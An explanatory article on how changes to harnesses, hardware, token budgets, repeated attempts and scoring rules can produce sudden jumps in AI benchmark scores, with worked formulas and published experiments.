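# Sudden jumps in AI benchmark scores caused by changes to hardware, tools or inference

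## What does a benchmark score measure, and what counts as a jump?

A benchmark in artificial intelligence (AI) is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Developers and outside testers run a model on the tasks and publish the percentage it solves. Forecasters plot the best published scores against time to judge how fast AI is improving. A score depends on both the model and the test set-up, meaning the software around the model, the tools the model can use, the amount of text it may produce, the machines involved and the scoring rule. Changing the set-up can raise a score sharply even when the model stays the same, and on a chart of the best scores this looks like a leap in AI itself.

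### From prompt to score

Early benchmarks for language models mostly posed questions and marked the replies. Agentic benchmarks give the model a job to do on a computer over many steps, which means that many more parts of the set-up can affect the score. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives a simple example in which the model must fix a security hole involving empty passwords in a program.

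The model is a large file of numbers, called weights. It takes in text and produces more text in small pieces, called tokens. It cannot open a file or run a program, so a separate piece of software, the harness (or scaffold), does that for it. The harness builds the first prompt from the task description, some standing instructions and a list of tools, such as commands for reading a file, editing it and running tests. The model replies with a request to read the login code. The harness carries out the request, adds the file's contents to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. This loop repeats, sometimes hundreds of times. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the harness into six parts: what the model observes, what stays in its context, the control loop, the actions it can take, the stored state, and the checks on its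 work.

Minor choices inside that loop can decide whether a task succeeds. If the model asks for an edit but leaves out the new text, one harness returns an error message and continues, while another eventually gives up. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Finding the Right Fit* that a harness named OpenHands had ended 55 runs after repeated identical errors. In 48 of those runs, one model, Kimi K3, kept sending the same incomplete edit. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on long tasks the harness may replace the older part of the conversation with a summary (compaction). It may also keep the model's private reasoning from earlier steps (retained reasoning) or discard it.

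Generating all this text takes inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering. Testers usually cap it with a token budget, a time limit or both. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line jobs, allows eight hours per task. In the leaderboard runs for that version, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens and sometimes hit its output limit, while Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. Sonnet 5 could score differently under a different cap, even with the same weights.

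Hardware can affect an agent's score through the machine that runs its commands and through the provider's servers that run the model. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes a statistics task on which some models begin by installing a large collection of data packages. Under a tight memory limit, the machine runs out of memory during the installation, before the model has written any of the solution. Across all of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the same Claude model in the same harness scored 6 percentage points higher with no resource limits than with the strictest ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks independently, found in *Why benchmarking is hard* (2025) that some providers cut replies short, and that one route to a model never correctly passed on the setting for how hard it should reason.

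Finally, the tester needs a scoring rule. In the password example, two tests check that the program rejects an empty and a missing password, and other graders assess code quality and the security log. The tester has to decide whether every check must pass or each one earns part of the mark, as well as how many attempts the model gets and how many must succeed. A model with a 75% chance on each attempt scores 75% on single attempts, about 98% if one success in three is enough, and about 42% if all three must succeed.

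*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) writes a score as B(M, H), a function of the model M and the harness H. The score also depends on the rest of the set-up and on chance, since two runs of the same model and harness rarely give exactly the same result.

The tasks in a benchmark also change. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. After the repairs, scores rose by up to 12 points, but the ranking of 19 agents hardly changed. A chart that combined scores from the two versions would show a jump that did not come from better models. Terminal-Bench now numbers its versions to account for this. A change to tasks, tools or machine resources raises the first number, and testers must run everything again. A change to the scoring alone raises the second number, and testers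 need only regrade the old attempts, which makes scoring the easiest part of a set-up to isolate.

### The size of a jump

A rise of 25 points may be ordinary on one benchmark and extraordinary on another, so a measure of jumps needs the earlier trend as its yardstick. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, expresses a discontinuity in years of progress at the earlier rate:

size of jump in years = (new result − trend prediction) ÷ earlier yearly gain

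Suppose scores on a benchmark have risen by 5 points a year and the trend predicts 40% for this year, but the new result is 65%. The jump is (65 − 40) ÷ 5, or five years of progress at the earlier rate.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* calculates the same quantity differently. In its example, the record was 600 units five years ago, the trend was 2 units a year, and a new development reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at that rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Subtracting the elapsed time is useful because a record that stands still for a decade and then returns exactly to the trend counts as a jump of zero.

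AI Impacts counts only jumps of ten years or more as substantial. That threshold suits ships and bridges, but few AI benchmarks have existed for ten years, so a five-year jump is very large for an AI benchmark.

The formula looks exact, but the prediction and the yearly gain both depend on how the analyst reads the past. Suppose the four previous yearly records were 20%, 25%, 27% and 35%. Several readings are defensible:

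| Reading of the earlier trend | Prediction | Earlier yearly gain | Jump to 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain over three years, in points | 40% | 5 points | 5.0 years |
| Last year's gain only, in points | 43% | 8 points | 2.8 years |
| Constant growth rate over three years | 42% | 20.5% | 2.3 years |
| Average gain over three years, in logits | 41% | 0.26 logits | 3.8 years |

The predictions differ by only 3 points, but the largest estimate of the jump is more than twice the smallest, mostly because the estimates use different divisors.

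The logit in the last row is the logarithm of the odds of success, ln(p/(1−p)). Unlike percentages, logits have no upper or lower limit. A rise from 50% to 55% is an increase of 0.20 logits, while a rise from 90% to 95% is an increase of 0.75, because it halves the remaining failures. This fits Anthropic's observation that a large improvement in capability can produce a small rise in score once a benchmark is nearly solved. The ceiling on percentages also limits the size of jumps. If a trend of 5 points a year already predicts 95%, no result can be more than one year early. But logits are undefined at 0% and 100%, and close to either end a single task can change them a lot.

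The size of a jump can depend heavily on the shape of the trend it is measured against. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of trends in technology, the nineteenth-century steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which steepens faster. AI Impacts normally assumes a linear or exponential trend, and calls a jump "robust" only if it clearly breaks from a well-formed trend. Whether a jump does so is a subjective judgement, and a benchmark with three or four earlier records will seldom provide enough data to support calling a jump robust.

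### What happens after the jump

A level shift raises scores once, after which they continue rising at their old rate, while a slope change alters the rate. The benchmark that has just reached 65% instead of 40% had been gaining 5 points a year, so the old trend would have taken it to 55% three years later. After a level shift, it would score 80% by then, still five years ahead of the old trend. If the rate had also doubled to 10 points a year, it would score 95%, eight years ahead.

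A jump and faster growth can occur together or separately. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, an experimental jet, set an airspeed record 19 years ahead of the trend, and average growth in the record rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour per year. Growth in the land speed record increased even more around the time of the first jet-propelled car, from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year, but AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more when it compared the records with a single straight line through all of them.

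A level shift and a slope change look the same on the day of a jump. AI Impacts waits for a second fast result in a row before it treats the higher rate as the new trend. There is some reason to expect a level shift when a tester adopts a better harness, because the gain from that change comes only once. But harnesses can keep improving, and a steady run of such gains would look like a slope change.

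The date of a record can also mislead, because a chart of records shows what people have tried and published, which may lag well behind what existing models could do. This happened in late 2025 with CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares AI agents, tested Claude Opus 4.5 in two harnesses. Its page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists 42.22% with CORE-Agent and 33.33% with a general-purpose harness. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that a week after the first results came out, the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the leaderboard's team that the model did far better in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. The leaderboard's *Claude Code* page gives 77.78% for the model in that harness. Anthropic puts the final figure at 95% after repairs to the grading, which had,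 among other faults, rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…".

Opus 4.5's score more than doubled within two weeks, although the model had not changed. Most of that rise was headroom, meaning score that an existing model could still gain from a better set-up. Nobody had yet done the elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its best performance. The Claude Code page also lists Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, at 46.67%, slightly above the newer Opus 4.5's score in CORE-Agent. Anyone relying only on the first Opus 4.5 results would have dated that level of performance months too late.

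### Separating the harness from the model

Usually a new model and a new harness arrive together, and the published record compares the old pair with the new pair. To find out which of them produced a jump, a tester has to run the two missing combinations as well. With invented scores:

| | Old harness | New harness | Gain from the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
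| New model | 35% | 80% | 45 points |
| Gain from the model | 25 points | 50 points | |

The record rises from 10% to 80%, a gain of 70 points. If the harness changes first, it adds 20 points and the new model then adds 50. In the opposite order, the model adds 25 and the harness 45. Neither order is more correct. The gains from changing each one alone add up to 45 points, and the remaining 25 appear only when the new model and the new harness work together. An analyst can split those 25 points evenly, which credits the harness with 32.5 points and the model with 37.5, but the even split is only a bookkeeping convention.

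Converting the scores to logits does not remove all of the joint effect of the model and the harness. The harness adds 1.35 logits to the old model's score and 2.01 to the new model's. If the gains were additive in logits, the new model with the harness would score about 68%, but it scores 80%.

Real grids contain joint effects too. Li and colleagues tested five models with each of four harnesses on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. Switching from OpenHands to PI, a leaner harness, lowered Claude Opus 5's score from 57.1% to 30.2% but raised GPT-6 Astra's from 49.2% to 60.3%. The average change for these two models, a loss of about 8 points, is far from either model's result. The difference is partly explained by how each model handles commands that hang. PI sets no default time limit on commands, but GPT-6 Astra sets its own limits on most of them.

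Zhang and colleagues treat a grid of two models and two harnesses as the smallest valid design, and they ran a three-by-three grid on 100 software repairs. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved it by 2.5 to 5. However, they had picked models that were close together on a leaderboard, which keeps the differences between models small by design. They also count six rank reversals in nine comparisons, but three of those depend on a gap of half a point, which is too small to mean much on 100 tasks. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a benchmark where the model mattered more than the harness, with scores spanning 4.9 points across five harnesses and 16.8 points across twelve models. The relative size of the two effects depends heavily on which models and harnesses a tester includes.

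A fair grid holds everything constant except the factors being compared. *MedicalHarness* (2026) fixes the tasks, model version, servers, context window, deadline and random seeds, and repeats runs to separate real effects from chance. The same design can test a token budget or a memory limit instead of the harness. For older records, the grid may be impossible to complete because the developer may have withdrawn the old model.

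The invented scores are also based on the assumption that the newer model gains more from the new harness, and the evidence for that is mixed. In one comparison described in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), the most capable model gained the most at the harder level of a benchmark of general assistant tasks. In another comparison, as models improved, the gains shrank for repairing software issues and grew for open-ended programming work.

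## Why can a small change in the set-up move a score a long way?

The same harness can raise one model's score far more than another's, largely because a percentage score does not rise in proportion to ability. The score also depends on how hard the tasks are for the model, how many steps it must get right in a row, how many attempts it has, and whether the scoring rule gives partial credit.

### The S-shaped curve

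While a benchmark is far too hard, better models still score close to 0%. The score climbs steeply once the typical task comes within reach, and it levels off when only the hardest tasks remain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used this pattern to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Their formula is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

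Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the slope of the curve. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The score in logits is α(C − D), so on any one benchmark a fixed gain in capability adds the same number of logits whatever the starting score.

The same gain in logits can add many percentage points or very few, depending on the starting score. Adding 2 logits multiplies the odds of success by about 7.4, which moves a score from 0.4% to about 3%, from 5% to about 28%, or from 50% to about 88%. A series of models that started at 0.4% and gained 2 logits a year would score 3%, 18%, 62%, 92% and 99% in the following years. Although progress in logits is steady, the third year adds 44 points and the first adds fewer than 3. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, the first year's gain is two or three extra tasks, which chance alone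 could produce.

The slope depends on how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. Tasks that are about equally hard become solvable at about the same time, which makes the curve steep. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models have gained about 0.55 units of capability a year. A new harness that helped as much as a year of model progress would therefore raise a score of 50% to 63% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and to 90% on one with a slope of 4.

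The formula has no separate term for the set-up, so any gain from a better harness raises its estimate of the model's capability. Ho and colleagues took many of their scores from outside sources, which often used different harnesses for different models. They also treat capability as a single number, although some models are much better at coding than at interpreting images. Still, the formula accounts for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results.

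Few real curves run from 0% to 100%. Guessing scores 25% on questions with four options, and faulty questions can keep even a perfect model below 100%. If a curve runs from 25% to 100%, it is steepest around 62.5%, so a score of 30% is on its flat lower end.

### Errors that compound over steps

An agent may have to get dozens of steps right to finish one task. If it succeeds at each step with probability p, and any error ruins the task, it completes a task of t steps with probability p^t. At 95% reliability per step, a 50-step task succeeds 7.7% of the time. At 99%, it succeeds 60.5% of the time, so a gain of 4 points per step raises the task's success rate by 53 points.

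Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give the longest task that a model can complete with a chosen success rate s:

length = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

| Reliability per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 50 steps | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 60% | 7.7% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 60.5% | 69 steps |
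| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 693 steps |

The formula assumes that the chance of an error is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and that the model never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues make both assumptions only for the derivation, and their own experiment contradicts the first. They gave models a list that paired common words with numbers. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but the accuracy of the best one, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns.

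Accuracy on individual turns also dropped as the conversation grew. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones with a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Past mistakes made new ones more likely, so success fell faster than p^t predicts when p is the accuracy at the first step. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, and removing old turns reduced it in models that answered directly. A harness or a reasoning setting can change how quickly errors build up.

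Error recovery has the opposite effect. Suppose a model gets 95% of steps right, and a new harness returns error messages that let it repair four out of five mistakes. Only 1% of steps then leave a lasting error, and success on the 50-step task rises from 7.7% to 60.5%, even though the model makes as many mistakes as before. Recovery also depends on the model. METR, a research organisation that measures the length of task AI agents can complete, read failed runs for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that newer models were markedly better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them.

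Two agents with the same average reliability per step can get very different scores. An agent with 95% reliability per step on every task completes about 7.7% of 50-step tasks. If its reliability is instead 99% on half the tasks and 91% on the other half, the average is still 95%, but it completes about 31% of them, nearly all from the easier half.

METR's results show compounding on realistic work. METR records how long skilled people need for each task, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Ord (2025) found in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that a constant chance of failure for each minute of human working time fitted the results reasonably well. Under that rule, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. A set-up that halves the failure rate per minute raises the success rate to its square root, so 1% becomes 10%,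 25% becomes 50% and 81% becomes 90%.

A constant failure rate is only a rough fit. It implies that the task length a model can manage 80% of the time is about a third of the length it can manage 50% of the time, but METR reports 80% lengths that are a quarter to a sixth of the 50% lengths. Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, and in February 2026 Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the failure rate probably falls during a task.

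Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, rejects that inference. If each task had a constant failure rate but the rates differed between tasks, the overall curve would look the same, because the long tasks that agents complete are disproportionately the easy ones. Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. Zhao found no evidence in METR's data that failure rates fall during a task, and in the older of two data releases, the results for five leading models suggested that they rise. That finding depends on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, and in the newer release the result changes with how METR obtained the human times. Nobody has yet settled how errors accumulate within a task, so p^t is a better guide to how sensitive long tasks are than to any particular score.

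### Repeated attempts

If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 2% and k = 100, that is 87%. But the benchmark score reaches 87% only if there is a way to recognise a correct answer, the attempts are independent, and every task is equally hard.

A test suite can often identify a working program, and a proof checker can identify a valid proof. A benchmark that accepts several submissions checks them itself. In most other settings the system has to choose one answer, often the most common. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) compared the two situations using 256 attempts by a small model at each of 500 maths problems. The correct answer appeared among the attempts for 88% of the problems, but it was the most common answer for only 45%. Choosing the most common answer gave almost no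 further improvement after about 64 attempts. When the answer a model tends to give most often is wrong, further attempts only make that answer more likely to be chosen.

Raising the chance of a correct answer on each attempt does not always improve the result of a vote across attempts. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) examines a sampling method that shifts probability towards answers the model was already likely to give. The method made correct answers more frequent, but it increased the frequency of the most common wrong answer by more.

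Attempts are not independent when they share a cause of failure, such as a faulty machine or misleading notes from an earlier attempt. Bay and Yearick found almost no such dependence when the same model attempted the same problem repeatedly under fixed settings. Differences in difficulty between problems had a far larger effect. Their model solved about 27% of the problems on a single attempt. If it had had the same 27% chance on every problem, it would have solved 89% of them within seven attempts. It needed 256 attempts to reach 88%.

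Suppose a model has an average 2% chance of solving a task on each attempt, but the chance is 18.2% for a tenth of the tasks and 0.2% for the rest. After 100 attempts at each task, it has solved practically all of the easier tasks and 18% of the harder ones, for a total of 26%. If every task had a 2% chance, the total would be 87%. With the uneven chances, the model needs about 1,000 attempts per task to reach 88%.

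*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found that, on each of 128 competition maths problems, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks by a constant factor with each extra attempt. The average over the benchmark shrinks much more slowly, roughly as k^(−b) for k attempts, because a few very hard problems come to account for most of the failures. If b is 0.3, halving the remaining failures takes about ten times as many attempts, so it makes sense to plot attempts on a log scale. On that scale, *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reported S-shaped curves for the share of problems solved at least once. Models in the same family had curves with similar slopes, shifted sideways from one another. A weaker model could therefore match a stronger one in its family by making a roughly constant multiple of the stronger model's attempts, provided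 that something could pick out the correct answer.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Suppose a task has ten checks and a model passes each one 90% of the time. If the checks are independent, the model passes all ten on 35% of its runs. A harness that raises the pass rate on each check to 97% raises the all-or-nothing score from 35% to 74%, but raises a partial-credit score only from 90% to 97%. Real checks often fail together, which reduces the difference between the two scoring rules, but all-or-nothing scoring still magnifies gains in this range.

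Researchers have debated this effect since 2023, but with larger models rather than better set-ups. Some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei defines emergent abilities as those that small models lack and large models have, and notes that they are hard to predict by extrapolating from smaller models.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that sudden jumps in scores often come from the metric. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit addition answer right half the time, it gets the whole answer right about once in a thousand attempts. At 90% per digit it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. Quanta Magazine describes how progress on addition looked gradual once the researchers counted correct digits. Multiple-choice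 marking has a similar effect, because a model gets no credit for a question until it rates the correct option as more likely than every wrong one. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under either exact matching or multiple-choice marking.

One reply is that many real tasks are all-or-nothing. A payment with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong person, and a program with nine correct steps out of ten does not run. For someone who needs a finished result, a jump in the strict score is a real jump in usefulness, even if the underlying skill grew slowly. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that the argument is also about what a metric shows about mastery of the task. A smooth measure helps a forecaster only if it can be used before the jump to predict when the strict score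 will rise.

Other researchers have looked for jumps that remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two large multiple-choice tests during training. Performance began to improve when the training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell below a certain level. This turning point remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct option or with a measure of squared error. It shows that improvement started late, but not that performance then jumped suddenly.

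*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models trained to add numbers from different random starting points fall into two clusters, one good and one poor. The clusters persist on a continuous measure, the largest error on any single token. That measure is still strict because it records only the weakest part of each answer, but the result suggests that some abilities arrive abruptly in an individual model. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) likewise found that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time. Such changes in small models may have little bearing on the benchmark scores of frontier models.

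*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should count as emergent if it looks sudden on a pass-or-fail metric but gradual on a finer one, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of such abilities as contested. Jumps caused by a change in set-up are easier to investigate than jumps caused by model size. A tester who has kept the old runs can mark them again with partial credit to see how much of the rise came from the strict pass-or-fail rule.

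### Where the same change matters most

Under all these mechanisms, the same change should add few points to a score near 0% or 100% and many to a score in between. The table shows how three changes would affect a range of starting scores. The last column assumes equally hard tasks, independent attempts and a reliable way to recognise a correct answer.

| Starting score | Add 2 logits | Halve the failure rate per step | Ten attempts instead of one |
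|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 3% | 6% | 4% |
| 5% | 28% | 22% | 40% |
| 25% | 71% | 50% | 94% |
| 50% | 88% | 71% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 98.5% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | almost 100% |

Each change raises a score most when the score starts at about 25%. The 2-logit increase can add at most 46 points, the halved failure rate 25 points and the extra attempts 70 points. If the tasks varied in difficulty, extra attempts would add less, and their gain would be spread over a wider range of starting scores.

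Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 78% after a change of harness, a gain of about 1.6 logits. The same gain would have raised a score of 2% to only 9%, and a score of 95% to 99%. Someone who tested the new harness on a much weaker or much stronger model might have concluded that harnesses have little effect on scores.

Scores near either end of the curve are hard to interpret. A score of 0% could mean that a model is just short of the steep part or far below it. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason, because few models have scored well on them yet. At the top, Hamilton objects that a logistic curve implies almost no failures on very short tasks, when even the best systems still make occasional random errors. Ord notes that two curves fit METR's results about equally well but differ by a factor of 20 in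 the task length they give for 99% reliability.

A tester can check the prediction by making the same set-up change for a weak, a middling and a strong model. The middling model should gain the most points, unless the change removes an obstacle that blocked nearly every task. Going from 1% to 90% takes a gain of 6.8 logits, more than three times the gain in the table's second column. A jump that large with the same model suggests that the model lacked something essential in the old set-up, such as memory of its earlier steps.

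## How far can more thinking and more attempts raise a score?

A tester can give a model more inference compute by letting it write more in a single attempt or make more attempts. A longer attempt (serial scaling) lets the model reason further, use its tools more and correct its mistakes. Several independent attempts at the same task (parallel scaling) give it more chances to find the right approach. Since 2022, single changes of this kind have raised scores by between almost nothing and about 40 percentage points, and some of the largest gains needed no new training.

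### From worked examples to reasoning models

In January 2022, language models still did badly on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. The largest version of Google's PaLM model solved 17.9% of them when its prompt contained eight example questions with answers but no working. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added the working to those eight answers in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. PaLM then wrote out its own working before each answer, and its score rose to 56.9% with the same weights. The previous record was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 with extra training on the task and a second model to check its answers.

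Longer output alone did not produce the gain. Another Google model, LaMDA, rose from 6.5% to 14.3% with chain-of-thought prompting, but scored only 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots before answering and 6.1% when it gave its reasoning after the answer. The smallest PaLM model fell slightly with the new prompt, from 4.9% to 4.1%, and Wei and colleagues found that small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. The gain also depended on the type of problem, as the largest PaLM stayed at 94.1% on one-step problems but rose from 42.2% to 94.7% on a set of multi-step problems.

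Two months later, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had PaLM solve each problem 40 times, with some randomness in its wording, and took the most common final answer. This works when correct attempts reach the same answer while wrong ones give many different answers. Voting raised PaLM's GSM8K score from 56.5% to 74.4%, again without training. Together, the two changes in procedure raised its score from about 18% to 74%, a gain of 2.6 logits.

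The next large gain did need new training. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that it had trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives results on AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, for o1 and for the earlier GPT-4o, with and without voting:

| | One answer | Most common of 64 answers |
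|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

Voting added 4 points to GPT-4o's score and 9 to o1's, while switching from GPT-4o to o1 added 65 points to the score for a single answer. Those 65 points combine the effects of training and longer thinking. A chart from OpenAI shows o1's accuracy rising smoothly with the logarithm of the compute it uses while answering, so the training seems to have made extra thinking useful. o1 reached 93% when OpenAI used a learned scoring function to pick the best of 1,000 answers, but that result depended on the scoring function as well as the extra attempts. On a set of hard science questions, voting raised o1's score by less than a point.

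Allowing more attempts had a larger effect in programming. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. It scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem, close to the middle of the human field. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the same model scored 362 points, above the threshold for a gold medal.

In December 2024 OpenAI let ARC Prize, the organisation behind the abstract grid puzzles called ARC-AGI-1, test a preview of o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model. GPT-4o had scored 5% on the puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which took 172 times as much compute. Both runs used about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the extra compute went into more attempts rather than longer ones. The extra attempts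 added 12 points, while the smaller o3 run had scored 71 points more than GPT-4o.

ARC Prize argued that no amount of extra compute would have taken GPT-4 that far. Step-by-step reasoning alone was not enough either, since o1 had scored only modestly when ARC Prize tested it on the same puzzles. But OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many of the 71 points came from it. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version.

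### The AI Security Institute's experiment

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a much broader experiment in June 2026. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, wanted to know how much performance the usual token budgets conceal. Their main experiment covered Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI, which came out between May 2025 and March 2026. All six models used the same simple harness on five benchmarks:

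- Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 86 command-line tasks
- SWE-Bench Pro, with 100 repairs and additions to real software
- FrontierMath, with 12 research-level maths problems
- Humanity's Last Exam, with 100 expert questions from many fields
- HealthBench Hard, with 100 medical conversations

The researchers added earlier data from two cybersecurity tests of an overlapping set of ten models. One test consists of 71 hacking exercises. The other, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network.

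On the main suite, each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, counting everything the model read and wrote. The harness compacted the conversation whenever it passed 130,000 tokens. The model could submit an answer, then revise it or try something else, up to 999 times. A run ended when the budget ran out, or when a second model judged that at least three submissions in a row amounted to the same answer.

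The researchers ran every task five times with feedback and five times without. Without feedback, the harness confirmed only that it had saved the answer. With feedback, it showed the model whether the answer was right or, on HealthBench, how many points the answer earned, and the run ended after a fully correct answer.

The researchers calculated scores at smaller budgets from the same runs. They noted how many tokens a model had used when it first submitted a correct answer, then counted the run as a failure at every budget below that number and a success at every budget above it. The table shows the average gain in score from the largest budget in common use to the budget in the experiment, with the spread across models after the ± sign.

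| Benchmark | Usual budget | Tested budget | Gain in points | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 15.5 ± 12.3 | 8.3 ± 7.5 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.9 ± 10.1 | 11.4 ± 12.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 1.2 ± 0.5 | 1.3 ± 1.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 0.3 ± 0.4 |
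| HealthBench Hard | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.5 ± 0.5 | 0.1 ± 0.2 |

The two large gains are uncertain. Their spreads are almost as large as the average gains, so a forecaster can't assume that any given model will gain 12 points. On 12 FrontierMath problems, 11.7 points is about one and a half problems. Some of these public problems may also have been in the newer models' training data. For Humanity's Last Exam, the usual 64,000-token limit covers only output, but the experiment also counted input. That may put the starting point too low and make the gain look somewhat larger than it is.

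The gain on Terminal-Bench was small, but the budget there grew by only 37%. When converted to a tenfold increase in budget, the average gain is about 9 points on Terminal-Bench, 12 on FrontierMath, 6 on Humanity's Last Exam, 1 on SWE-Bench Pro and 0.1 on HealthBench. The Terminal-Bench figure is extrapolated far beyond a narrow range, though all six models were still improving when they reached the cap. Many Terminal-Bench tasks also have time limits far shorter than the one used for the 7.3 million figure, and for the shortest the usual budget is under a million tokens. A tester who started from that smaller budget would have found more room for improvement.

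HealthBench is the clearest case where extra tokens did not help. The token budget grew 625-fold, but every model's score levelled off within the first 16,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra compute helps when a task lets the model put it to use, such as by searching, running code or checking its own work. A medical conversation without tools offers few such opportunities. They also say that the harness or the automatic grading may have hidden a gain.

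All ten models were still improving on the hacking exercises near the cap of 50 million tokens. Three of the five models tested on The Last Ones were still improving near its cap of 100 million. The other two levelled off, the oldest after completing few of the steps and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, after completing most of them.

### Newer models and larger budgets

Newer models generally scored higher at the largest budgets, and on some benchmarks they also gained more from each increase in budget. On FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, the newer model had the steeper curve in 12 of the 15 possible pairings of the six models. The pattern was stronger on the hacking exercises. On Humanity's Last Exam, the newer model had the steeper curve in 8 pairings, about what chance would give, and SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench showed no clear pattern.

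In a task-by-task comparison, newer models solved tasks that older ones did not solve at any budget in the experiment. On most benchmarks, they were also more consistent on the tasks they could solve, but the number of tokens used per solved task did not clearly change between generations on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. Many of a new model's extra successes come late in a run, so a small fixed budget can hide part of the difference between an old model and a new one.

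Newer models tended to gain less from extra attempts on Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench, because they more often got the answer right the first time.

### Which submission should count?

The scores above are generous in that a run counts as solved if any of its submissions was right, even if the model submitted a wrong answer afterwards. This rule also applies to runs without feedback, where neither the model nor a user would know which answer to keep.

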